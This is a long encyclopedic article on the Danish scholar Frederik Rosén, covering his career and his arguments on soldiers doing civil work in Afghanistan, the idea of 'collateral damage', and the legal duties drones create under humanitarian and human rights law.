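# Frederik Rosén: career and work on war, drones and cultural heritage

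## Who is Frederik Rosén, and what posts has he held?

Frederik Rosén is a Danish political scientist who directs the Nordic Center for Cultural Heritage and Armed Conflict (CHAC), a research organisation in Copenhagen. He has written about the law of drones and about the relation between armed forces and civilians, including the civilians they kill, who are the subject of his book *Collateral Damage*. Since about 2014 he has worked mostly on what happens to monuments, museums and archives in war, and he directed a NATO-funded research project on the subject.

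The fullest short biography of Rosén is *Frederik Rosén*, from Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's centre for global affairs, which hosted him in the academic year 2023–2024. Its one paragraph covers his doctorate, two earlier posts and his directorship, but gives no dates. Title pages, conference programmes and a former employer's research database date his career fairly well up to 2014 and less precisely after that.

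### Copenhagen and DIIS

The earliest dated evidence of an academic post for Rosén is a 2009 working paper, *Third Generations Civil-Military Relations and "the new revolution in military affairs"*. The Danish Institute for International Studies (DIIS) commissioned and published it, but Rosén did not yet work there. The DIIS database lists his affiliation as the Department of Political Science at the University of Copenhagen, without a job title, and marks the paper "externally published", a label for work done under another affiliation. He was probably writing his doctorate, and he may also have taught in the department around 2009 and 2010, though the affiliation alone does not establish this.

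He completed his doctorate in political science at the same university. DIIS files his 250-page thesis, *Figures of Security* (2011), under political theory. His later writing discusses treaties and court rulings, but his biographies list no law degree, nor any degree before the PhD.

Rosén next went to DIIS, an independent public research institute in Copenhagen that studies globalisation, security, development and foreign policy. Its stated tasks include assessing Denmark's foreign policy situation and informing politicians, the media and the public. According to a description archived by the University of North Texas Libraries in 2009, DIIS was then one of two institutes under the Danish Centre for International Studies and Human Rights, along with the Institute for Human Rights. DIIS also carries out defence and security studies every year, and one of these became Rosén's first large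 piece of work on heritage.

In 2013, when DIIS published Rosén's working paper on drones, *Extremely Stealthy and Incredibly Close*, it introduced him as "Project Researcher", a title that usually means a contract tied to one project. By the following year he was a senior researcher (*seniorforsker*) in International Security, according to the front matter of *Krig og kulturarv* ("War and Cultural Heritage", 2014), a Danish report he wrote with Anne Østrup. Østrup was a lawyer and doctoral fellow at the University of Copenhagen's law faculty. The report examines whether Denmark fulfils the 1954 Hague Convention, the main treaty on protecting cultural property in war. DIIS published it as part of its studies for the Danish Ministry of Defence.

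Rosén was very likely still at DIIS in the spring of 2017, though no document gives the date he left. The institute's database lists him at an expert meeting in Paris in November 2015, where participants discussed whether the Responsibility to Protect, a doctrine about shielding populations from mass atrocities, could extend to cultural property. It also lists him as an external examiner at his old department on 4 January 2017 and as an invited speaker at *War, Art and Culture*, a conference in Philadelphia, from 4 to 6 April 2017. These entries don't include a job title, but an institute has little reason to record the talks of someone who has left.

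### The law faculty

Rosén has also been associate professor in the University of Copenhagen's Faculty of Law, though the dates of this post are harder to establish than those of his others. Perry World House lists it among his "prior positions", as does the author biography in *The Preservation of Art and Culture in Times of War*, which he edited with Finkelstein and Gillman. The book came out in September 2022, so he had left the post by then.

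The start date is an estimate. Danish universities normally reserve associate professorships for people with a doctorate, which rules out most of the time before 2011. The 2014 report lists a law faculty affiliation for Østrup but only DIIS for Rosén. He therefore probably held the post sometime between 2015 and 2022, and the years after April 2017 fit best unless he held two jobs at once.

Rosén's later biographies leave out another affiliation. In September 2018 he spoke at a workshop of the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm. The institute's recording, *War and cultural property in the era of identity wars* (2018), introduced him as coming from the Centre for Advanced Studies at the Norwegian Academy of Science and Letters. A temporary fellowship would explain both the affiliation and its absence elsewhere. CHAC's record of a lecture at the same institute that month confirms that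 the talk took place.

Rosén has written for the Danish Ministry of Defence and lectured to officers as an outside researcher. His biographies list no post at a defence ministry, a military academy or any other Danish or Nordic defence body.

### CHAC and its tie to the university

CHAC says it was founded in 2017 to sustain the projects and networks of a NATO-funded research project, "Best Practices for Cultural Property Protection in NATO-led Military Operations" (2015–2017). Rosén has led the centre since around its founding. It advises international organisations, governments, armed forces and museums on the role of cultural heritage in current conflicts, and describes its method as bringing the humanities into defence and security policy.

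CHAC's *Activities* has fifteen entries between June 2018 and September 2021, including a workshop at NATO headquarters in Brussels, a roundtable at NATO's command in Naples, a summer school, a lecture to Austrian officers and a contribution to a UNESCO expert meeting on international law. All fifteen appear under Rosén's name. That may only mean that he ran the website, but it is also consistent with CHAC depending heavily on him.

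CHAC's legal status is less clear. It calls itself an "independent international research organisation" in one place and a "research collaboration" elsewhere. It also says it is "anchored" at the University of Copenhagen's Department of Cross-Cultural and Regional Studies, and it uses the department's address on the university's southern campus. "Anchored" is not a legal status, and it could mean that the university pays people at CHAC, is responsible for its work or only hosts it.

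Christensen's doctoral thesis, *Museums and the Securitization of Cultural Heritage* (2023), is firmer evidence of the connection. It examines what happens to museums when governments begin to treat heritage as a security matter. She wrote it in that department between 2019 and 2023, with money from the New Carlsberg Foundation, a Danish art foundation, in a collaboration that included the National Museum of Denmark and CHAC. The title page lists Rosén as one of her two supervisors, and as both adjunct associate professor in the department and director of CHAC. So by June 2023 he had a formal university role, and CHAC had helped train a researcher there. An adjunct post is usually a looser tie than ordinary employment, however, and the thesis does not show when his began or whether it continues.

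The directorship has better recent documentation. In June 2024 the Swedish National Heritage Board put him on the programme of a Nordic-Baltic conference in Stockholm, *Cultural Heritage and Cultural Resilience* (2024), for a talk on heritage and security titled "A Nordic Lead in NATO" and a session on cultural property protection in the armed forces. On 28 May 2026 he sat on a panel about restoring trust in the 1954 Hague Convention and its Second Protocol of 1999 at Hanaholmen, the Swedish-Finnish cultural centre in Espoo, Finland. The programme lists him as CHAC director and is the most recent dated confirmation of the post, which makes it the best evidence of his position in late 2026.

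### Biographies that have aged or disagree

Some online profiles of Rosén are out of date. Hurst's *Frederik Rosén*, a page by the publisher of *Collateral Damage*, still lists him as a senior researcher at DIIS, and the bookseller Alibris uses nearly the same text but calls him a "research fellow" there. He had left that job by 2022 at the latest. The difference in title probably reflects his promotion or a loose translation from Danish, and it would be a mistake to count "research fellow" as a separate post.

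Oxford University Press made a different error. The author note under Rosén's blog post about drones dates *Collateral Damage* to 2014, but the book came out in December 2015 or January 2016. Most likely, someone wrote the note from the publisher's schedule and never corrected it when the book was late. The mistake matters a little because it would put the book before or alongside his first heritage report, although the book came out a year or more after the report.

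Perry World House calls him "co-author" of *The Preservation of Art and Culture in Times of War*, but the College of the Holy Cross catalogues the book as a collection of chapters that Finkelstein and colleagues edited. "Editor" is the accurate description. Editors choose and shape the chapters, but the arguments belong to whoever wrote each one.

The last discrepancy concerns how long he has advised governments on heritage. The 2022 book says he had done so "for a decade", which would mean he started in 2012, and Perry World House says "more than a decade" a year later. But his first substantial publication on the subject dates from 2014, and his 2013 work was still about drones. He may have given advice before he published on heritage, but scholars usually supply such biographical notes themselves, and people often round up to figures like "a decade".

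### Two bodies of law

Rosén trained as a political theorist, but many of his arguments turn on the difference between two branches of international law.

International humanitarian law (IHL), which NATO texts call the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to a war may fight. Soldiers may attack enemy fighters and military objectives even when they expect civilians to die, provided that the expected harm is not excessive in relation to the military advantage they anticipate. They may not aim at civilians, and they must take precautions in attack, which means doing what is feasible to verify the target and limit harm to civilians. Article 57 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions contains this duty, which also binds states that never joined the protocol because it has become customary law. In the Oxford blog post, Rosén gives the example of a commander who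 has binoculars and must use them before firing shells. As he explains it, commanders decide what is feasible by weighing a precaution against the time it takes, the tactics it may reveal, and the risk to their soldiers and equipment.

IHL protects objects as well as people. Rosén and Østrup explain that the 1954 Hague Convention requires states to begin protecting cultural property in peacetime. In war, states may carry out attacks that could damage it only in special circumstances, and they must not use it in ways that expose it to destruction. They must also act against looting. Rosén and Østrup stress that after ratifying such a treaty, a state must still pass laws, issue orders and take practical steps to put the rules into effect.

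Human rights law, by contrast, is based on the claims that individuals have against a state. It applies in peacetime and does not automatically stop applying when a war begins. Its standard for killing is much stricter than IHL's. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, state agents may ordinarily use lethal force only when it is absolutely necessary, for instance to save someone from unlawful violence, and the state must investigate the deaths it causes. IHL generally allows soldiers to attack an enemy fighter who is asleep in a house, whereas the ordinary human rights standard would require them to consider first whether they could arrest him. Lawyers disagree about how far IHL relaxes that standard when both bodies of law apply, and courts have often tried to interpret the two together.

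The other difficulty is to whom a state owes these duties. It usually owes them to people within its jurisdiction, which mostly means its own territory. But the European Court of Human Rights has several times applied the convention where European states controlled territory or persons far from Europe. Lawyers call this extraterritorial jurisdiction, and it raises the question of how much control a state must have for the convention to apply. In an essay that DIIS introduced under the title *The End of Military Justice in Europe?*, Rosén argued that human rights law has also shifted legal authority over military affairs in Europe from military justice systems towards civilian ones, and that the two have become entwined as a result.

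## How has he explained soldiers' civil work and the killing of civilians in war?

Rosén's early work is about armies that take on the reform of another country's civil government. He published three versions of his argument. The DIIS working paper *Third Generation Civil-Military Relations and the 'New Revolution in Military Affairs'* (June 2009) contains most of the evidence. The other two are *Third-Generation Civil—Military Relations*, an article in the journal *Security Dialogue* (December 2009), and *Moving Beyond the Security-Development Nexus* (2010), in *PRISM*, a journal of the US National Defense University. When the working paper came out, he was a PhD fellow in Copenhagen and a visiting fellow at Brown University in the United States.

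### Three generations of civil-military relations

For most of the Cold War, scholars of civil-military relations studied a domestic problem: the army a state needs to defend it is also strong enough to overthrow it. Rosén sets this problem aside and counts his generations of civil-military relations from the time soldiers began working among civilians abroad.

The first generation is the peacekeeping of the 1990s, when UN "Blue Helmets" worked close to aid workers in humanitarian emergencies. Aid organisations rely on all sides seeing them as neutral, and having soldiers nearby made this harder. The second generation is the Provincial Reconstruction Teams in Iraq and Afghanistan, mixed units in which soldiers provided security for political advisers and development experts. Even a slight connection with coalition troops could expose aid workers to Taliban violence.

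In both cases people could still tell military work from civilian work, and they argued about how close the two should come. Rosén uses "third generation" for cases where that difference disappears because the army itself does the civil work. It does this in organisations that overlap with foreign police missions, contractors and the host country's ministries. He thinks this attracts less attention because it does less visible harm to aid workers' neutrality. The main disagreement is about which tasks an army should have.

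### Police reform in Afghanistan

His example is Focused District Development, a police reform programme that the US military started in Afghanistan in 2007. According to Rosén, none of the country's 433 police units was working properly in summer 2008.

The programme treated each district's police as a unit. American planners and the Afghan Interior Ministry proposed a list of districts, and President Karzai gave final approval. An assessment team, with places for Afghan officials, the UN and the European Union's police mission, then visited each district to find out what its police lacked. The district's whole police force left for eight weeks of training while a national police unit guarded the district. Mentors came back with the officers and stayed to supervise them.

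The US command planned to do much more than train police. A police force also needs a payroll, prosecutors and a ministry that can run it, so the command worked on judicial reform and on the ministry's ranks and logistics. Many mentors inside the ministry came from DynCorp, an American contractor. The State Department held their contract, but in practice they worked under the military command. By the winter of 2008–2009 the Americans were presenting the programme as the ministry's own, which Rosén considered "somewhat pro forma" because the ministry had so little capacity. The mentoring was so close that he found it difficult to tell the ministry's policies from those of the US military, which was also carrying out airstrikes.

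Rosén travelled to Afghanistan in 2007 and 2008, interviewed staff at embassies, aid organisations, the EU mission and the US command, and obtained the programme's unpublished concept paper. This is good evidence of how the command organised the work, but he admits there is much less evidence of whether it succeeded, because nobody was evaluating the programme systematically. The evidence he did find was discouraging. Police hid their good weapons and brought old ones to the training centres. One force in Kandahar province arrived for assessment with no weapons or vehicles. In April 2008 only 746 of the 2,358 military mentors that the programme required were in the country.

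### Are the limits on an army's work only norms?

Rosén claims that an army can learn any kind of task and that limits on its functions rest "purely on normative assumptions" about its role. He accepts that present armies lack the skills for many jobs, but he treats this as a practical matter, separate from the question of what they should do.

His own account of the EU police mission makes that separation look doubtful. He presents European unease about soldiers training police as a central reason for the mission's reluctance to join the American programme, but norms were probably one obstacle among several, and perhaps not the largest. The mission had trouble filling even half of its 400 posts, while the US command had about 6,000 people. When the Americans invited the mission to co-chair their working group on the rule of law, it liked the idea but declined because it could not find suitable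 staff. Canada supported the programme from the start and still struggled to allocate 5 million dollars for its part in Kandahar.

Later evidence counts more strongly against the claim. John Sopko, the US inspector general for Afghan reconstruction, said in Army Times' *US military officers relied on TV cop shows to train Afghan police* (2017) that military aviators, infantry officers and civilian contractors had trained over 100,000 police. One American officer told Sopko's staff that he had watched "Cops" and "NCIS" to learn what to teach. Sopko called the resulting police a paramilitary force. His office, SIGAR, later examined the whole effort in *Police in Conflict*, which deals with the US failure to create an effective Afghan police force. HSToday's summary of that report, also titled *Police in Conflict*, attributes the failure partly to training that prepared police to fight the Taliban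 at the expense of law enforcement.

Rosén could fairly answer that this is the lack of skill he had already conceded, and that the inspector general was judging almost twenty years of work by many agencies. But people who object to soldiers training police often do so because they expect soldiers to train the police to be soldiers too. Their norm is partly based on a prediction about results, and in Afghanistan that prediction was largely correct.

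Rosén was also less neutral than his method suggests. He writes in the working paper's foreword that it does not settle whether it is good or bad for armies to work on civil government, but he also calls the cooperation between the Americans and the EU mission "urgently and unquestionably desirable" under the circumstances because, he argued, no other workable programme existed. He held up Norway's small police mission as an example for Denmark. The mission kept attending the programme's weekly meetings despite objections from Oslo and kept asking about female police, and by late June 2008 the US command was ready to open a training centre for women.

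Rosén takes the theory behind the case from the sociology of social systems, in which each part of society has its own code for sorting the world. Courts, for example, sort acts into lawful and unlawful. Rosén suggests that the army's code is readiness to deliver adequate force at the right place and time. Even a school that soldiers build belongs to the military system if its purpose is to support that readiness. Once the army also runs police reform and health care for their own sake, partners no longer know what kind of organisation they are dealing with.

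Whether this was new is debatable. Rosén concedes that CORDS, a Vietnam War programme that joined military advisers with American aid officials, already pursued third-generation relations. He excludes the American occupation of Germany after 1945 because it was military government, and because neither the army nor Washington accepted governing civilians as a legitimate military function. "Generation" therefore works better as a name for a type of relationship than as a guide to chronology. This type of relationship became an international dispute in Afghanistan because so many governments and organisations had to decide whether to join. According to DIIS, he argued in a later essay on military justice that scholars of civil-military relations had also neglected the legal side of those relations.

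### The argument of *Collateral Damage*

In *Collateral Damage* (2016), his book on civilian deaths, Rosén again asks what an official category allows an army to do. Law is prominent in the book, which moves from urban warfare, legal responsibility and compensation to theology, accidents and private force.

He begins with a definition from the US Department of Defense, which Alexis Bushnell, a human rights scholar, quotes in her 2016 review for the LSE Review of Books. It covers unintentional or incidental harm to people or objects that would not be lawful targets in the circumstances. Such harm is lawful if it passes a version of the proportionality rule, the limit that international humanitarian law sets on excessive harm to civilians. The definition weighs the harm against the "overall" military advantage. Article 51 of the 1977 Additional Protocol, as EJIL: Talk!'s *Joint Symposium* quotes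 it, is worded more narrowly and requires the advantage to be "concrete and direct".

Under this definition, collateral harm can still be a crime, because an attack may cause too much of it. Whether a collateral killing is lawful therefore also depends on a judgement about proportion. Rosén's argument is about lawful collateral harm.

Rosén's central argument is that the term "collateral damage" makes a claim about deaths rather than describing them. In a passage that Bushnell quotes, he writes that "a certain political claim" moves an accident into this category and into the domain of governance. Suppose a bomb aimed at an arms depot also kills a family next door. The physical facts are the same whether people call the deaths an accident, a crime or collateral damage, but anyone who uses the last term also asserts that somebody had the authority to put the family at risk. Rosén still insists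 that the subject is "humans decomposing in raw pain" and not a social construction.

The claim is partly right. Whether the deaths count as lawful collateral damage depends on some ordinary facts, such as whether the building held weapons and what the commander expected to happen. An investigator can check these and may find that the commander was lying. But there is no common unit for comparing a destroyed depot with a dead family, and the attacker is the first to judge what is excessive, so authority matters a great deal in that judgement. It is more accurate to say that "collateral damage" combines a description with a claim.

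### Theodicy and the Lisbon earthquake

To explain why people accept such claims, Rosén turns to theodicy, the attempt to explain why a good and all-powerful God permits suffering. The philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz argued that God chose the best of all possible worlds, so its evils belong to a greater good. After an earthquake destroyed much of Lisbon in 1755, Voltaire, Rousseau and Kant returned to Leibniz's argument. In Rosén's reading, theodicy is an attempt to close a gap "between promise and performance" in the image of God, and he thinks modern states have the same problem. A state that promises protection and humane conduct but kills children with its bombs can keep its authority if it can present the deaths as the regrettable side effect of a good purpose.

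The comparison with theodicy describes well how governments defend themselves after a bad strike, but it explains the legal rule much less well. The problem of evil is so hard because an all-powerful God could have prevented the earthquake, whereas a commander has limited weapons and information. Theodicy also justifies whatever has already happened, while the proportionality rule applies before an attack and can forbid it. Nothing in Leibniz corresponds to an attack that the commander has to cancel.

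Rosén could reply that there is a historical connection as well as a resemblance. Christian theologians developed the distinction between intended and merely foreseen harm, and just war theory carried it towards modern law. That is true, and the book also covers just war theory. But this history concerns moral rules about intention, and one can trace it without discussing the Lisbon earthquake or the problem of evil.

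He offers two other explanations. In *Why we simply 'walk away' from the victims of collateral damage*, a short essay for Hurst Publishers on the book's theme, he writes that the rule rests on a political agreement that originated with "the powerful and the privileged". This explains the rule more directly, since states negotiated the 1977 text and had an interest in being able to keep bombing. The second explanation is reported in *Book reviews* (2017), in *International Affairs*, according to which Rosén starts from something like original sin, with the rule leaving legal room for imperfect judgement, skills and weapons. That accounts for missed targets and mistaken identities, but not for the commander who bombs a depot knowing that a family lives next door, which is the case the rule mainly exists to govern.

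Conway-Lanz's *Collateral Damage*, an earlier book with the same main title, follows American policymakers and the public from the atomic bomb through the Korean War as they tried to reconcile sparing civilians with the way modern armies fight. It is narrower than Rosén's account but traces causes more clearly. Given this earlier book, the statement by Rosén's publisher that a "methodical examination" of the subject was noticeably absent seems exaggerated, at least for the United States.

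### What do states owe the victims?

Rosén's essay for Hurst applies the argument to the coalition bombing the Islamic State. The coalition had carried out 10,000 airstrikes and, by his account, acknowledged 21 civilian deaths. He argues that when a state classes a death as collateral damage, it insists that it owes the relatives nothing. If it pays them, it does so out of goodwill. At the DIIS seminar *The Paradox of collateral damage* (2016) in Copenhagen, he discussed the same problem of how governments and the public give ever more attention to civilian deaths while denying any responsibility towards the dead.

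Rosén is right that the law gives survivors of a lawful attack no claim to compensation. In *Compensating Collateral Damage in Elective International Conflict*, Reisman (2013) likewise argues that a remedy under the treaties requires a legal violation, not just an injury. But Rosén's phrase "no responsibility whatsoever" goes too far, because an attacker must still take precautions and answer for excessive harm.

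Those remaining duties are worth little if nobody investigates reports of civilian deaths. In March 2017, Rosén told the Danish newspaper Information that the United States and its allies spent far too little on such investigations (*Antallet af civile tab eksploderer i Mosul og Raqqa*, 2017). According to the University of Southern Denmark's *Zero civilian casualties*, the coalition said in its defence that it took extraordinary precautions. The article also cites a Human Rights Watch figure of 2,286 civilian deaths from Western airstrikes. That figure is later than the coalition's count of 21, so the two are not directly comparable, but the large gap supports his suspicion.

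Reviewers mostly liked the book. Bushnell called it "intellectually engaging", although she found that some sections "may be esoteric". The *International Affairs* reviewer noted "sometimes sweeping language" but thought Rosén was right to draw attention to the duty to investigate deaths under human rights law. O'Driscoll (2017) reviewed it together with a book on war crimes in *Collateral Damage*, for *Small Wars & Insurgencies*, and the publisher quotes that journal as calling Rosén's book "genuinely original". The publicly available parts of these reviews do not test the theodicy argument closely. Before the book came out, *Collateral damage*, a notice on the blog Geographical Imaginations, placed it beside Patricia Owens's 2003 essay on accidents in "humanitarian" war and Emily Gilbert's work on military payments to victims. Later scholarly use is harder to find.

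### Can a private firm claim collateral damage?

Private companies offer a way to test the idea that collateral damage depends on authority. Rosén uses the example of the Ford Pinto, a car with a defective fuel system that Ford recalled in the 1970s after deaths and injuries. The case became notorious when journalists published a Ford analysis that compared the cost of safer fuel systems with a money value for lives. Military planners also weigh expected deaths against a benefit, but the public was outraged at Ford. Bushnell reports that Rosén uses this contrast to ask why people let a central government identify collateral damage but refuse a company the same power.

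He answers that people are attached to a "Judeo-Christian vision of centralised authority". He thinks the usual worry about private military companies, that they break the state's monopoly on force, hides this deeper attachment. If private actors could make the claim successfully, political authority would be less centralised.

The Pinto is an awkward example, though, because the law does tolerate foreseen deaths from private activity. Governments let companies sell cars knowing that some buyers will die in them. A manufacturer usually has to pay when a defect causes a death, and Ford lost in court, whereas a state that kills civilians in a lawful attack normally owes no compensation. The clearer difference between Ford and an air force is therefore whether they must compensate victims, which is the subject of one of Rosén's own chapters.

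The law of war also depends less on the state than he suggests. Chatham House's *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities* (2018) treats the proportionality rule as binding on armed groups as well as armed forces. A rebel commander can therefore cause civilian deaths without breaking the rule. Rebels in a civil war have no immunity at home, however, so the government can still prosecute them for murder.

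Private military firms usually fight for somebody else. The United Arab Emirates hired 1,800 Latin American veterans for the war in Yemen, according to NDU Press (2019). Such a force can invoke the proportionality rule as part of a state's campaign, and the state remains answerable for what the force does on its behalf. A company that bombed for its own profit would have no comparable authority, and prosecutors would probably treat the deaths as murder. Rosén is right that authority separates these cases, but it doesn't need a theological origin to do so. It can be the authority of a government that gives the orders and can be held to account for them.

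## What legal duties does he think drones create?

Rosén's work on drones deals with what an army has to find out before it attacks, whereas most of *Collateral Damage* deals with how states account for civilians they have already killed. He set out the argument in a 2013 DIIS working paper, *Extremely Stealthy and Incredibly Close*, and published a version in the *Journal of Conflict and Security Law* in 2014. His Oxford blog post, which DIIS lists as *Drone technology and international law* (2013), condenses it for general readers. DIIS republished the post in April 2016 as *Lifting the fog of war* with the argument unchanged, so its prices and predictions date from 2013.

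### From remoteness to proximity

Critics of drones at the time often wrote about how a pilot in Nevada could kill someone in Pakistan at no risk to himself. Lawyers mostly argued about whether particular killings were lawful. They disagreed especially about "signature strikes", in which operators attack unidentified people because their behaviour fits a pattern.

Rosén thought this debate neglected what drones let an army see. The pilot is far away, but the camera is close to the people on the ground and can stay there for hours. He places the drone at the end of a long history of seeing in war, from hilltops and watchtowers to binoculars, balloons, radar and satellites. He describes drones as a surveillance and weapon system that a state can use to patrol and control territory, rather than as solitary planes.

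Rosén bases two legal arguments on drones' ability to watch people. The first is that an army that sees more can do more to spare civilians, so international humanitarian law requires more of it. He sums this up as "seeing and knowing triggers obligations". The second is that a state that can watch and strike people anywhere in an area may have enough control over them to have human rights obligations towards them.

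He presented parts of this work in Copenhagen. DIIS lists a talk on the European Convention and the limit to drone warfare at the *4S/EASST Annual Conference*, a joint meeting of two science-studies associations, under October 2013. The meeting probably took place in October 2012, though, which would make the human rights argument older than the working paper. In December 2013 he spoke on "Drones and Responsibility" at *An Open World*, a university conference that aimed to update the physicist Niels Bohr's 1950 open letter to the United Nations.

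*In the Eye of the Beholder?* (Karlsrud and Rosén, 2013) discusses UN peacekeepers' use of drones to protect civilians. The Security Council had allowed the UN's peacekeeping department to hire surveillance drones for its mission in the Democratic Republic of Congo. A mission that watches an armed group approach a village has less excuse for staying in its camp if seeing the threat creates legal duties.

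### The duty to look before attacking

The duty to take precautions under Article 57 continues after planning ends. Besides verifying the target and choosing weapons and tactics that limit harm to civilians, commanders must call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. A drone can help with each of these by showing who goes in and out of a building, when the street outside is empty, and whether a family arrives while there is still time to call off the attack.

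Rosén concludes that commanders who have drones must use them "to the greatest possible extent" to take due care. He applies this duty to every weapon, because Article 57 covers attacks in general. An artillery battery with access to a drone must use it before shelling a farmhouse, just as a drone crew must study its own video. He expected that even ground attacks might soon be unlawful unless the attackers used a drone in this way first.

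Drones have since come to be widely used alongside other weapons. The Center for the Study of the Drone's *Unarmed and Dangerous* (2020) describes how small, inexpensive, unarmed drones help other weapons find and hit their targets. An early example was Russia's use of surveillance drones over Ukrainian soldiers in the Donbas. The duty Rosén describes is now more practical because a camera is often there already. But the Center also found that such drones can extend the range of strikes and make them deadlier, so whether civilians benefit depends on whether anyone uses the images to call off a strike.

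### What a commander may weigh against it

Article 57 requires only feasible precautions, so a commander may weigh them against time, secrecy, and the risk to soldiers and equipment. Rosén argues that in most drone attacks only the risk to equipment remains, because a stealthy drone can arrive long before the attack without alerting the enemy and carries no crew.

He then compares the prices of a B-2 bomber ($3 billion), a large armed drone called the Reaper ($17 million) and a small surveillance drone called the ScanEagle ($100,000). Few people would blame a commander for refusing to risk a B-2 and its crew to get a closer look at a house within range of enemy missiles. But a B-2 costs as much as about 176 Reapers or 30,000 ScanEagles, so the price of a ScanEagle is a poor excuse for not looking. Rosén says only that the difference in price should count, and gives no rate at which a commander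 may trade aircraft against civilian lives.

The B-2 bomber is an odd choice for the comparison because nobody would send one just to observe a house. Its $3 billion price is about right for 2013 only if it includes a share of the development costs, but even without them the bomber would be far more expensive than either drone.

A more serious problem is that the list leaves out scarcity. In *The New Way of War*, Gross (2016) cites an estimate that the US military needs about thirty people to operate a Predator or Reaper and another eighty to analyse what it sends back. These demands limited American drone operations over Syria in 2014. A drone that checks one house for civilians cannot watch another house or protect a patrol at the same time, and a commander may reasonably consider that. Gross also points out that an enemy can jam the radio link.

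Time also matters more than Rosén allows once the duty extends beyond drone strikes. His claim that equipment is the only remaining limit fits a planned killing, where the crew may have followed the target for days. Soldiers under mortar fire may have only a minute or two to shoot back, so the duty covers them in principle but will often require very little.

### Is there already such a duty?

Gross, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, gives the most substantial reply to Rosén. He cites Rosén's journal article for the point that drones ease two old difficulties with precautions, the lack of time and the danger to scouts. But he finds no treaty specifically on drones in armed conflict and no customary rule that obliges states to use them. A customary rule requires consistent practice by states and a belief among them that the law requires it, and he finds little such practice and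 no such belief. He instead derives a duty from the basic principles of the law of armed conflict, and he wants lawyers to work out its limits case by case.

Gross and Rosén defend slightly different duties, however. Gross is largely concerned with whether an army must attack with an armed drone, as a more precise weapon, when it could use something cruder. That is hard to require in general. He notes that precision is unnecessary where there are no civilians, and that in a dusty city street a helicopter's unguided cannon may be more accurate than a laser-guided missile. Rosén's central claim is about using drones to observe targets before an attack, whatever weapon is then used. It needs no new rule about drones, because Article 57 already requires commanders to verify their targets by feasible means.

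His wording still goes further than the legal provision, because "feasible" usually means practicable in the circumstances, including the military ones, which is less than "the greatest possible extent". The journal article, as Gross quotes it, is narrower and ties the duty to cases where there is doubt about whether civilians will die. A fair reading is that a commander must have a reason for not using an available drone, and that there will sometimes be a good one.

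The duty also falls unequally on different armies. Rosén applies it to states that possess drones, so a rich army has to check more than a poor one. According to *Above the law* (Krebs, 2023), the military lawyer Michael Schmitt has likewise argued that parties to a war may bear different burdens of care depending on their technology. Some lawyers object because the law of war is supposed to bind all sides equally, but the same rule can demand more of an army that is able to do more, and the word "feasible" seems to require this.

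Gross raises a harder problem. If owning drones creates duties, a government might spend its money on other weapons to avoid them. He asks whether the duty must then extend to buying or developing drones, and whether states that have the technology must share it. Rosén's binoculars example doesn't settle these questions, because it assumes the commander already has a pair.

Andrew Sullivan's political blog, The Dish, quoted the argument in *Drones In The Fog* (2013), within days of the Oxford post. According to DIIS, by 2016 the article had ranked among the three most-read in its journal every month since publication.

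### When seeing is not knowing

Rosén writes as if more video will bring more knowledge. He says drones seem to lift the "fog of war" from critical parts of the use of force, and he looks ahead to conflicts of "total visibility". A text in the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) casebook makes a more guarded claim, that drones can reduce the risk to civilians by improving situational awareness, provided their users comply strictly with humanitarian law.

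The American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 is strong evidence for caution. Three days after a deadly attack on the airport, American forces were looking for a white Toyota Corolla because they had intelligence that the local branch of the Islamic State would use one in another attack. Drones followed a white Corolla for about eight hours. According to Krebs, who draws on the partly released military investigation, analysts thought the driver's route was an attempt to avoid cameras and mistook the containers he loaded for explosives. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was an engineer for an aid organisation, and the containers held water. The strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

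Trees and a courtyard roof blocked some of the view, and the picture was too poor to show the civilians in or near the courtyard. The investigators also blamed confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. Eight hours of watching seems to have made the analysts more confident in their initial mistake. After commanders approved the strike, a report came in that the attack would not take place until the next day, but the people following the car did not want to lose sight of it and went ahead with the strike.

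The difference between seeing and knowing is even clearer in an earlier Israeli case. In January 2009 Israeli soldiers in Gaza ordered about a hundred members of the Al-Samouni family into one house. The next morning, staff in a war room saw a grainy drone image of five men carrying firewood outside the house and mistook the wood for rocket-propelled grenades. The shelling that followed killed 21 people. Soldiers on the ground had known that the house was full of civilians, but the image apparently outweighed whatever the battalion had reported.

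Krebs agrees with Rosén that the available technology affects what counts as a feasible precaution, and she doesn't conclude that armies should give up drones. But her cases suggest that the duty he describes is incomplete. An army that must use its cameras should also have to check the video against other information and make sure that commanders hear from analysts who disagree. Otherwise it could cite hours of video as proof of its care even if nobody had seriously tested its first guess. Investigators found that the Kabul strike broke no law.

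Rosén makes one brief remark about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human operator. He predicts that drones will become "increasingly robotized" and says that such weapons "raise many questions", which he sets aside. He says the surveillance advantage of robotic drones supports the same argument about seeing and knowing. He takes no position there on whether states should ban autonomous weapons or who should answer for their mistakes.

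### Do drones bring people under the European Convention?

Rosén's second argument concerns European states, since the United States is not a party to the European Convention on Human Rights. If the convention applied to people under a European state's drone, that state would have to follow the convention's much stricter rules on killing and investigate any deaths among them.

The European Court of Human Rights recognises two main ways a state can have jurisdiction abroad. The state may control an area, as Turkey has controlled northern Cyprus, or its agents may have a person in their power, for instance after an arrest. Rosén argues that drones combined with advanced weapons give a state a degree of control over territory and people that "easily mirrors" some of these cases. He adds that this control is sometimes more effective than that of soldiers on the ground.

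When he wrote this, the leading case on air attacks was against him. In *Banković v. Belgium* (2001), a survivor of NATO's bombing of Serbia's state broadcaster in Belgrade and relatives of those killed sued the alliance's European members. They argued that NATO had controlled the airspace almost as completely as Turkey controlled northern Cyprus. The Court declared the case inadmissible, holding that jurisdiction is mainly territorial and that a state does not acquire it over people simply by harming them. Rosén could distinguish the case because a drone can stay over a town much longer than a bomber, but being able to kill people from the air is still very different from governing them.

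*Al-Skeini v. United Kingdom* (2011) was more helpful to him. It concerned six Iraqis who died in and around Basra in 2003, while Britain was an occupying power. The Court held that Britain had jurisdiction over civilians killed in its security operations because it had taken on some of the powers of a government, including responsibility for security. It also accepted that a state can owe people abroad only those rights that fit its control over them. A drone operator, for example, cannot give anyone a fair trial but can refrain from killing them. The difficulty for Rosén is that Britain had thousands of soldiers in the area and was carrying out public functions there, and a drone fleet provides neither.

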